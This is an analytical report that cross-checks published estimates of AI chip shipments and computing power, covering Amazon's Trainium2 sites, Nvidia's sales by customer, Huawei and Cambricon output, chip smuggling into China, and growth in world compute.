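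Evidence that Epoch AI cites already pointed to a higher share than 41 per cent. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew by 150 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, to 2.5 times its previous level, as Project Rainier came into use. If all the growth came from the new sites, they accounted for about 60 per cent of that revenue. At that share, customers were renting about 1.7 million chips. For the total to reach 2.5 million, Amazon would have needed to keep another 800,000 for itself. SemiAnalysis, however, considered Anthropic's use much larger than Amazon's own needs.

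Epoch AI's estimate of the chips at the two sites may also be too high. If the middle values of the two shares were right, Amazon's total would imply only about 810,000 chips there, a fifth fewer than Epoch AI estimated. That difference is within the margin of error for the sites. Errors in the Indiana and Mississippi estimates are unlikely to cancel out, because an error in the number of chips per building would affect both in the same direction.

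The best check on the number of chips per building is a company statement from October 2025, but its scope is unclear. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2s were running in Indiana. Seven buildings with 65,000 chips each would hold 455,000, which is reasonably close. But Amazon also wrote that month that Project Rainier had nearly half a million Trainium2s and was spread over multiple data centres in the United States. If that number covered the 12 buildings then operating at both sites, each held only about 42,000 chips, and the end-of-year count should have been 670,000. Dividing 670,000 by the middle shares gives a total of 1.15 million, which is too low instead of too high. The interview is better evidence because the executive named the state.

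Project Rainier may also have a site in Pennsylvania, according to a person familiar with the project cited by Albergotti (2025) in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*. Nobody had reported this location before.

### Checking Amazon's totals with 2026 site data

By 23 March 2026, Epoch AI counted 16 working buildings at New Carlisle, with the computing power of 686,000 H100s, or about 1.04 million Trainium2s. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* had predicted a similar number for Amazon's largest site, just under a million. Adding the 320,000 Trainium2s in Mississippi to Epoch AI's figure gives 1.36 million.

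These chips fit within Amazon's April total of more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, over half of them Trainium. The first buildings at both sites opened in June 2025, so most of the 1.36 million probably arrived during those 12 months. Amazon also bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia's compute revenue over the four quarters to April 2026 was about $188 billion, enough for 4.7 million chips at $40,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon accounts for about 9 per cent of Nvidia's sales, or roughly 420,000 chips. Adding these to the 1.36 million gives 1.78 million, which leaves more than 300,000 for newer Trainium3s and chips at other sites.

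Amazon's February total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is a stricter test. Amazon was adding about 110,000 chips a month in late 2025, and at that rate the total would have reached nearly 1.6 million by late March. Only about 200,000 of those chips would then be outside the two sites. The same calculation for December gave 370,000, and there is no obvious reason for that number to have fallen. Probably either the five newest buildings were not yet full or each building holds somewhat fewer than 65,000 chips.

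Anthropic, the main user, wrote in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2s, which also suggests a lower count. It would probably have given a higher number if it had been using all 1.36 million at the two sites. But another customer may be using some of the Mississippi chips, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as only a speculative user there.

Satellite images are more useful for checking when chips came into use. Epoch AI understood that Amazon planned to have 1 million chips at New Carlisle by the end of 2025. But images from February 2026 showed unfinished generators at five of the 16 buildings, so the site probably reached 1 million about three months late.

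Converting New Carlisle's computing power into a number of chips has since become harder. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the two buildings that opened in October 2026, compared with about 750 for the first 16 buildings. The higher figure is close to Epoch AI's assumption for future Trainium3 buildings, so it seems to expect Trainium3 chips in the two newer buildings. Treating the whole site as Trainium2 would therefore overstate the number of chips.

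### Assigning chips to owners

For most companies, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing total sales of each type of chip among the buyers, rather than from individual sites. It assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon and all TPUs through 2025 to Google. To divide Nvidia's chips, it combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For 2025 it assigns about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 per cent to Oracle.

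Nvidia's statements about its largest customers are hard to compare because the group it describes changes. For most of 2025, it said that large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta, made up about half of its data-centre revenue. For the quarter to January 2026, it reported slightly over half for a group that included Meta. The largest companies' share had therefore fallen, even though the two figures are almost the same.

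A company's share of revenue also differs slightly from its share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less per chip. If these buyers account for a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar, by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Epoch AI raises its chip counts for the largest buyers by 3 to 6 per cent, assuming that these buyers account for half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10 per cent.

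xAI, now part of SpaceX, is an exception. Epoch AI estimates its chips from its two Colossus data centres in the Memphis area, which had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. This method usually gives a number slightly below what xAI owns, because chips can arrive before a building is ready to run them.

Site counts can also test the shares assigned to other companies. By September 2025, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 250,000 H100s. Oracle bought them, and its estimated share of Nvidia's sales implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of that year. About half would then have gone to Abilene. This is plausible because the site is used by OpenAI, Oracle's largest cloud customer. If Abilene had held more chips than Oracle was estimated to have bought, the estimate of Oracle's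 share would have been too low.

Abilene also shows how easily rented chips can be counted twice. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them. Press reports could attribute the same 100,000 chips to any of these companies. Epoch AI assigns them to Oracle, as the owner, and estimates what each AI developer uses in a separate dataset, *Data on AI Chip Users* (2026). Adding the totals for owners and users would count rented chips twice. Lists of sites can also count the same chips twice. Pilz and colleagues set aside 92 possible duplicates when they compiled their dataset of AI supercomputers.

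### How many chips are outside the known sites

Pilz and colleagues collected their data mainly from public reports, up to early 2025, and then compared it with estimates of how many chips each company had. The table shows some of the results. The figures for Amazon, Google and Tencent cover purchases in 2024 only.

| Company | Estimated chips | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
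| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | None identified | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | None identified | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | None identified | 0% |

The range for Microsoft comes from a shipment estimate. Pilz and colleagues assumed that Microsoft had bought 19 per cent of their estimated total of 2.5 million to 4.5 million H100s and H200s. If the total was 3.5 million, as Nvidia's revenue suggests, Microsoft would have had 665,000, and the dataset would include 18 per cent of them. Omdia's estimates for Microsoft in 2023 and 2024 add up to 635,000, which gives almost the same coverage.

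Coverage varies too much between companies to use one company's rate for another. Applying Meta's rate to Microsoft's 118,000 known chips would imply a fleet of only 276,000, less than half of Omdia's figure. The dataset is even less complete for custom chips and includes under 4 per cent of Google's TPUs. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Nvidia and AMD publicise large installations to attract more buyers, while companies that use their own chips have little reason to describe more than a few of their installations.

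Many of the missing chips may be in large data centres, rather than small ones, whose owners have never described them or have not confirmed how many chips are in one place. For example, Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023, but Pilz and colleagues left them out because Amazon did not specify whether each cluster was on a single site.

Satellite images reveal some of these sites without the owner's cooperation, and Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. Its data-centre database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 per cent, according to *AI data centers*. By late November it had 96 sites, and on 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database mostly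 leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and probably misses many sites under 100 megawatts.

The known sites give a minimum for the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, enough to run about 10 million H100s at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU. Their computing power is probably higher than this suggests because many sites have newer chips that do more computing per watt. Colossus 2, for example, has over a third more computing power than New Carlisle but uses less electricity. The 10 million minimum is still a weak check on estimates of world shipments, because Epoch AI estimates that total sales had already reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

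Epoch AI calculated the 46 per cent figure by comparing the computing power at known sites with its own estimate of chip sales. Dividing the sites' computing power by 46 per cent to get a world total would therefore only reproduce the sales estimate, including any errors in it.

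## Chinese chips and Nvidia's sales to China

Estimates for China are the hardest to check. Huawei, the largest Chinese seller of AI chips, does not publish how many it makes or sells. Huang left China out of his totals for Hopper and Blackwell, so those totals cannot be used to check estimates of Nvidia's sales there. Smugglers also bring in chips that no company reports as sales to China. The best check is the annual report of Cambricon, which is much smaller than Huawei.

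### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The 910B has one compute die, and the newer 910C, which Huawei began making in small numbers in 2024, has two.

For 2024, Epoch AI found that most analysts put shipments of Huawei's 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, while the Financial Times reported 200,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had used the lower figure, but its sales database now has about 400,000. For 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C. After the year ended, the market-research firm IDC put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

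| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | |
| 36kr, a Chinese news site | 400,000 (910B only) | |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 |
| US Commerce Department | | At most 200,000 |
| IDC | | 812,000 |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI's 2025 total relies mainly on SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, so it is not separate from their estimate. IDC's figure is within 1 per cent of theirs, but IDC may also have drawn on their work, which they published seven months earlier.

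Bloomberg reported only about 300,000 910Cs for 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's number. Those chips would contain 600,000 dies, so someone may have confused dies with packages, but SemiAnalysis seems to be counting packages. It calculates that 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory are enough for 1.6 million packages, or eight stacks each, which is the right number for a whole 910C.

### The Commerce Department's 200,000

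In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. The 200,000 figure is a quarter of most other estimates.

The difference between production and sales can't explain the gap. If Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025 but shipped 812,000, it must have taken more than 600,000 from stock. That is more than the highest estimate of its 2024 shipments, 507,000, and those chips had already left the company.

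Counting dies would widen the gap. The 805,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's forecast contain about 1.46 million dies, while 200,000 dies would be enough for only 100,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a TechInsights finding that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix made the critical components of the 910C. All the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 would need about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed, so the TSMC dies alone could have supplied them all. Huawei could therefore have shipped 800,000 chips even if Chinese factories could make dies for only 200,000.

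This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure. They expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Second, China made very little high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so the figure can't cover only chips with Chinese memory. If the explanation is right, Kessler was counting chips with Chinese dies and foreign memory. Whatever Kessler meant, 200,000 looks far too low as a count of the Ascends that reached customers.

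Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory to make as many chips as the higher estimates suggest, though this does not show that it made them. China stockpiled about 13 million stacks of this memory before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight, so SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast of 805,000 chips requires 5.8 million stacks, or 7.3 million if a fifth of the packages fail.

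### Cambricon's published counts

Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, gives revenue of 6.5 billion yuan, up 453 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the report also says that Cambricon produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436. Most were Siyuan 590 data-centre chips, but the totals include small, cheap "edge" chips for equipment outside data centres.

To remove the edge chips, Epoch AI first worked backwards from the growth rates in the report. Production rose by 409.84 per cent and unit sales by 201.57 per cent, so in 2024 Cambricon produced about 25,042 units and sold 38,943. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,042 were all Siyuan 590s and that the other 13,901 units sold were edge chips. Cambricon's edge revenue that year was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 would represent 7,204 chips:

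117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 data-centre chips

The assumption that all 25,042 units produced in 2024 were Siyuan 590s is questionable, because the production figure covers every product line. It would mean that every edge chip Cambricon sold that year came from older stock. But this has little effect on the 2025 result, which would be 117,436 if Cambricon sold no edge chips in 2025 and about 103,000 if it sold twice as many as Epoch AI estimates.

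Outside estimates can now be compared with a figure accurate to within several per cent. Goldman Sachs expected Cambricon to make 142,000 chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, or to ship 145,000, according to Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China’s NVIDIA Cambricon*. The first number is 11 per cent above actual production. The second is 32 per cent above Epoch AI's count of data-centre chips sold, so the forecast looks much better as an estimate of production than of sales. IDC's later figure of about 116,000 is only 5 per cent above Epoch AI's count, but IDC may have taken it from Cambricon's annual report, which came out about three weeks before news of IDC's figure.

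Cambricon also provides a test of estimating chip sales by dividing revenue by price. Its data-centre products brought in 6.476 billion yuan in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *寒武纪2025年净利20.59亿元首度扭亏 拟分红6.32亿元* (2026). In September 2025, press reports put the Siyuan 590's market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing by those prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, 2 to 27 per cent below Epoch AI's count, probably because large customers paid less than the market price. Dividing the revenue by Epoch AI's count gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per chip.

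Inventory would have been a much worse guide, because most of the 3.17 billion yuan increase in Cambricon's inventory during 2025 must have been components and unfinished chips. At the average selling price, the increase would equal about 54,000 chips, but production exceeded sales by only 10,237 units.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia sold the H20 in China from February 2024 to April 2025. The analysts who estimated that it shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 put the revenue at more than $12 billion, or roughly $12,000 per chip.

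Nvidia's reported revenue supports the estimate of 1 million H20s. China accounted for about 13 per cent of its sales in 2024. That share of its $102.3 billion in compute revenue for fiscal 2025 is $13.3 billion, which would buy 890,000 to 1.33 million H20s at Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $15,000 each, or 1.09 million at the middle price. The true number could be somewhat lower if gaming chips made up a larger share of Nvidia's sales in China than elsewhere.

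Omdia estimates that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips. Together that is a little under half of the million, which is plausible for the two largest Chinese buyers. Omdia may have undercounted their purchases, because its total for four American cloud companies was a quarter below Nvidia's own figure. If it missed the same share of the Chinese purchases, ByteDance and Tencent bought about 610,000 chips between them. That would still leave nearly 400,000 H20s for other Chinese customers, so the estimates don't conflict.

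Adding the roughly 400,000 H20s from the quarter to April 2025 brings the total from 1.09 million to 1.49 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 1,495,352, but it uses Epoch AI's data, so the close match is not independent confirmation. The price is also too uncertain for the last four or five digits of that figure to be meaningful.

ChinaTalk puts sales of earlier chips at about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Adding the H20s, which make up more than three-quarters of the total, brings Nvidia's legal sales to China to around 1.9 million chips.

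The H200, a much faster chip, will make these sales harder to estimate from revenue. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had not shipped any H200s to China under its new export licences by January 2026. According to Legis1, the first official confirmation that shipments had begun came at a congressional hearing in July. From then on, analysts have to estimate a new price and product mix for China.

### IDC's count of the whole market

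IDC estimated that Nvidia, AMD and Chinese companies shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025. It attributed 2.2 million to Nvidia, 1.65 million to Chinese companies and 160,000 to AMD.

IDC's Nvidia figure is far too high to cover only flagship AI chips. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China up to April 2025, only around 500,000 of them in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips would add about 280,000 for the year. Some H20s sold in 2024 may have reached customers inside servers in 2025, but even counting every H20 would leave 700,000 cards unexplained. IDC probably included cheaper cards, as TechInsights seems to have done in its worldwide count for 2023.

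The same question applies to IDC's figure for AMD, which is five times Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese buyers had received only 32,500 of the MI308X, AMD's equivalent of Nvidia's H20.

These definitions affect the finding that drew the most attention, that Chinese companies had 41 per cent of the market. If Nvidia had shipped only the 500,000 H20s and IDC's other numbers were right, the Chinese share would have been about 70 per cent. But IDC's Chinese total may also include cheaper products, so the share for powerful chips is uncertain.

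Among the Chinese companies, IDC placed Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, second to Huawei with about 265,000 cards. Baidu's Kunlunxin tied with Cambricon at 116,000. DIGITIMES's total is much lower. Its *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025, which implies about 900,000 for 2025. Huawei's estimated 800,000 and Cambricon's 110,000 already add up to more than that, even without T-Head or Kunlunxin. DIGITIMES must therefore have a lower number for Huawei, perhaps because it does not class every Ascend as high-end.

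### Huawei's output in 2026

In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The 1.6 million figure is in dies, while the 1.5 million figure is in chips. The 910C and its successor, the 950, each have two compute dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 two-die chips, or 1 million chips in total if all the dies not used for the planned 910Cs went into single-die 910Bs.

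Patel and colleagues had expected output to fall in 2026. They thought Huawei would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory and that Chinese suppliers would make only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But Huawei seems to have avoided part of the shortage by designing one version of the 950, the 950PR, to use a slower and more plentiful type of memory.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026:

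| Chip | Estimated output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign memory, helped by smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total matches the Wall Street Journal's, but half of it is based on a press report about Huawei's plans for the 950PR. Epoch AI also describes its estimate of smuggled memory as highly speculative. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market, which would be at least 1.06 million chips if that share refers to DIGITIMES's count of Chinese-made accelerators.

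### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median estimate for physical chips is 466,000. The H100-equivalent figure is higher because many of the chips were Blackwells, each counted as about two and a half H100s.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, with 90% interval | H100-equivalents, with 90% interval |
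|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

CNAS, an American think tank, announced its estimate in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own estimate for 2025, and Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS method.

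Epoch AI combines two estimates. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips that left legitimate supply chains. Two cases account for most of these. In the first, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing roughly 80,000 chips, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 missing. Missing chips are not necessarily in China, and most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

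Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected smuggling. It assumes that known cases make up 10 to 80 per cent of the total, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as many chips as a rate of 80 per cent. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

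Epoch AI's final range is narrower than either method's range because it averages random draws from both. But both methods rely partly on the same cases and press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public.

Worldwide totals based on Nvidia's sales already include chips smuggled into China, because Nvidia recorded revenue when it sold them to a server maker or a buyer in another country. Adding 466,000 smuggled chips to such a total would count them twice. Huang's count of 4 million Hopper chips outside China probably includes some that were smuggled in, perhaps as many as 280,000 by Epoch AI's estimates.

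Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad can cause a similar double count. ChinaTalk puts the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but about 1 million of that is in foreign data centres.

Unlike smuggled finished chips, smuggled components can increase the number of chips made. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei includes 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory, which do not appear in Nvidia's sales. These chips add to the world total unless another company would have used the same memory in its own accelerators.

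## From chips shipped to computing power in use

A million Blackwells can do far more arithmetic than a million H20s, so a count of chips has to be converted before it measures computing power. Some of the chips in a count have also failed, and others are still waiting for a building or for electricity. The computing power in use is:

C = Σ (N × r × s × a)

N is the number of chips of one model delivered so far, and r is that model's peak computing rate divided by the H100's. Of the chips delivered, s is the share that have not failed or been retired, and a is the share of those remaining that are installed and switched on. Summing over all models (Σ) gives a total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI publishes N × r, so its totals cover all the computing power delivered, whether or not it is running.

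The table applies this first step to the third quarter of 2025, using the estimates that Epoch AI had on 28 January 2026.

| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.03 million | 2.37 million | 2.3 |
| Google | 0.78 million | 0.80 million | 1.0 |
| Amazon | 0.58 million | 0.39 million | 0.7 |
| Huawei | 0.20 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 |
| AMD | 0.11 million | 0.20 million | 1.8 |
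| Total | 2.70 million | 3.89 million | 1.4 |

Nvidia sold 38 per cent of the chips but 61 per cent of the computing power. Its lead was probably slightly larger, because Epoch AI later cut its estimate for Amazon.

### The cost of confusing dies with packages

A standalone B200 has a rated computing power of about 2.3 H100s. The version in Nvidia's racks is about 10 per cent faster. Epoch AI counts every Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s because buyers get most of them in racks.

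Huang's 6 million Blackwell dies make 3 million packages, worth roughly 7 million to 7.6 million H100-equivalents. Anyone who takes the 6 million for packages and multiplies by the rating of a package gets twice that. The extra 7 million or more do not exist, yet they equal almost half of the 15 million that Epoch AI gave as a minimum for the whole world less than three months later. (Multiplying the number of dies by the rating of one die gives the right answer.)

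Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, may have counted dies as whole chips. The paper estimates how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world's chips could run, starting from a statement that Nvidia had announced sales of over three and a half million Blackwell processors. Shiller cites no source for the statement, but the closest match is Nvidia's slide of March 2025, which gave 3.6 million dies ordered by four cloud companies. Shiller treats the number as whole chips sold, assumes that it represents about 60 per cent of world output, and arrives at the equivalent of about 5 million Blackwells a year. Starting from the 1.8 million packages that those dies would make, the same steps would give 3 million.

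The starting figure was still about right for 2025. Nvidia probably sold 3.5 million to 3.8 million Blackwell packages that year, because many other customers bought them and the four companies kept ordering. The error from doubling the unit happened to offset the error from leaving out other buyers. An error of this size would hardly affect Shiller's conclusions anyway, since the estimates of the number of digital minds span several orders of magnitude.

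### Number formats and achieved speed

A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. With fewer bits, it can do more operations per second, but each is less precise. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits because it understands that the major laboratories now widely use that format to train and run models. At 8 bits, the H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion at 16 bits, but that figure assumes the chip skips half the numbers, so a rate quoted without its format and method can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

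The choice of number format usually has little effect on the comparison, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. But for chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate, which makes them look about half as fast relative to an H100 as they would in a 16-bit comparison. A 4-bit comparison favors newer chips. According to the specifications Shiller lists, a B200 runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode, so a laboratory that can use 4-bit numbers could count a B200 as 4.5 H100s.

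Peak rates also leave out the time chips spend waiting for data from memory and from each other, and large training runs often achieve less than half of the peak. Chips may lose different fractions of their peak because, as Epoch AI notes, they differ in memory and in how stable their software is. An H100-equivalent of AMD's MI300X may therefore do more or less work than an H100-equivalent of Google's TPUs. The conversion to H100-equivalents is most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic.

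Running a finished model depends much more on memory than training one does. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, but counts as exactly one H100. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, which understates its usefulness to Chinese companies that want to run models rather than train them.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index, listed in its *AI chips*, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Both rates come from the same chip sales, so a growth rate means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

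### World totals since early 2025

Epoch AI's first estimate, in early 2025, covered only Nvidia. It started from the data centres Epoch AI knew about, which accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and scaled up to cover all of that revenue. After subtracting failed chips, Epoch AI estimated a total of 3.9 billion trillion 16-bit operations per second (90 per cent interval 3.6 to 4.7 billion trillion), equivalent to about 4 million H100s.

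Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the next total, which covered five designers, at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the data to 8 January. The quarterly estimates add up to 18.1 million after the revisions later that month, although they stop in early autumn 2025 for AMD and around the end of October for Nvidia and Google.

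| Period covered | What the total includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| To early 2025 | Nvidia chips in operation | About 4 million |
| To autumn 2025, first version | Chips delivered by five designers | More than 15 million |
| To autumn 2025, revised | The same | 18.1 million |
| To the end of 2025 | Chips delivered, by owner | About 20 million |
| To autumn 2026 | Chips delivered, extrapolated | A little over 40 million |

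The 20 million figure comes from a correction in April 2026. Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents that it had counted twice and said they were around 5 per cent of the total.

The last row is a rough calculation from growth rates. With the lower count for Amazon, the quarterly data give about 16 million at the end of September 2025. If the 2.6-fold growth applies to this total, it reached about 42 million a year later. Adding up new sales instead, which Epoch AI estimates grow 2.5-fold a year, gives about 44 million.

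The near-quadrupling between the first two rows partly reflects wider coverage, so it overstates the year's growth in the world's computing power. In the revised data, 6.7 million of the 18.1 million come from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which the early 2025 total left out. Nvidia's own total grew 2.4-fold in ten months, from 4.7 million at the end of 2024 to 11.4 million by late October 2025.

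Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, but its total still excludes Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and those of several smaller Chinese designers. Including them would probably add little to the total. Even a million extra chips, each a fifth as fast as an H100, would add only 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the total for the end of 2025.

### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which differ in what they measure and over what period.

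| Published | What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Nvidia computing power in operation | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold (2.2–2.5) |
| January 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold (2.7–4.1) |
| October 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter | Since 2024 | About 2.5-fold |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. Growing 3.3-fold a year means doubling every seven months, and growing 2.5-fold a year means doubling every nine months.

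Changes in coverage affect the January figure. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so their chips enter the total all at once. Total sales rose 4.1-fold from 2023 to 2024 in the revised data, but sales by Nvidia and Google, the companies covered in both years, rose only 3.1-fold. Epoch AI expects little effect on the growth rate because the newly covered companies made up less than 10 per cent of production in early 2024. Their share was that small in the running total, but they made up a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024, and Epoch AI fitted its trend to quarterly sales.

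The incomplete final quarter has the opposite effect, lowering the growth estimate. For Nvidia it covers less than four weeks, so treating it as a full quarter makes sales appear to collapse. Fitting the same kind of trend to all five designers gives 3.9-fold growth using only complete quarters and 3.4-fold growth when the incomplete one is included. For Nvidia, the only designer covered throughout, the complete quarters give 3.3-fold growth. The published rate is therefore reasonable, and its wide interval includes all of these results.

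The October figure avoids the coverage problem by starting in 2024, when the data already include all five designers. It also leaves out 2023, when, by Epoch AI's estimate, quarterly sales grew about sixfold as Nvidia introduced the H100. Most of the apparent slowdown from 3.3 to 2.5 therefore comes from dropping that exceptional year. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

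Revisions to the method have been smaller than the growth in computing power. The higher TPU estimate of January 2026 added about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, the Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million, and the double count in April was about 1 million. Companies bought about 1.3 million H100-equivalents a month in the third quarter of 2025, so each revision was less than a month of purchases. The revisions matter much more for estimates of a single company. The Trainium2 correction, for example, removed more than a third of Amazon's computing power in the data.

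### Failed and retired chips

Nobody knows how long AI chips last on average, so Epoch AI based its estimate on two records of GPU failures. In the Titan supercomputer, 18,688 Nvidia GPUs tracked over six years had one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 268 GPU-related failures, or one per GPU every nine years. Epoch AI chose a value between the two and assumed an average life of five years, with about two-thirds of chips lasting between three and a half and six and a half.

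The effect of chip failures on the total depends on how old chips tend to be when they fail. The table applies four assumptions to the revised quarterly data.

| Assumption | Computing power lost by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Average life of five years, few early failures | 1% |
| Constant failure rate, as in Meta's training run | 10% |
| Average life of three years, some early failures | 11% |
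| Constant failure rate, as in Titan | 27% |

The last row is very pessimistic because both records include faults that a restart or repair could fix. Permanent failures must have been less common, and the true loss is probably below 10 per cent. Nvidia and the cloud companies have repair records that could settle the question, but they don't publish them.

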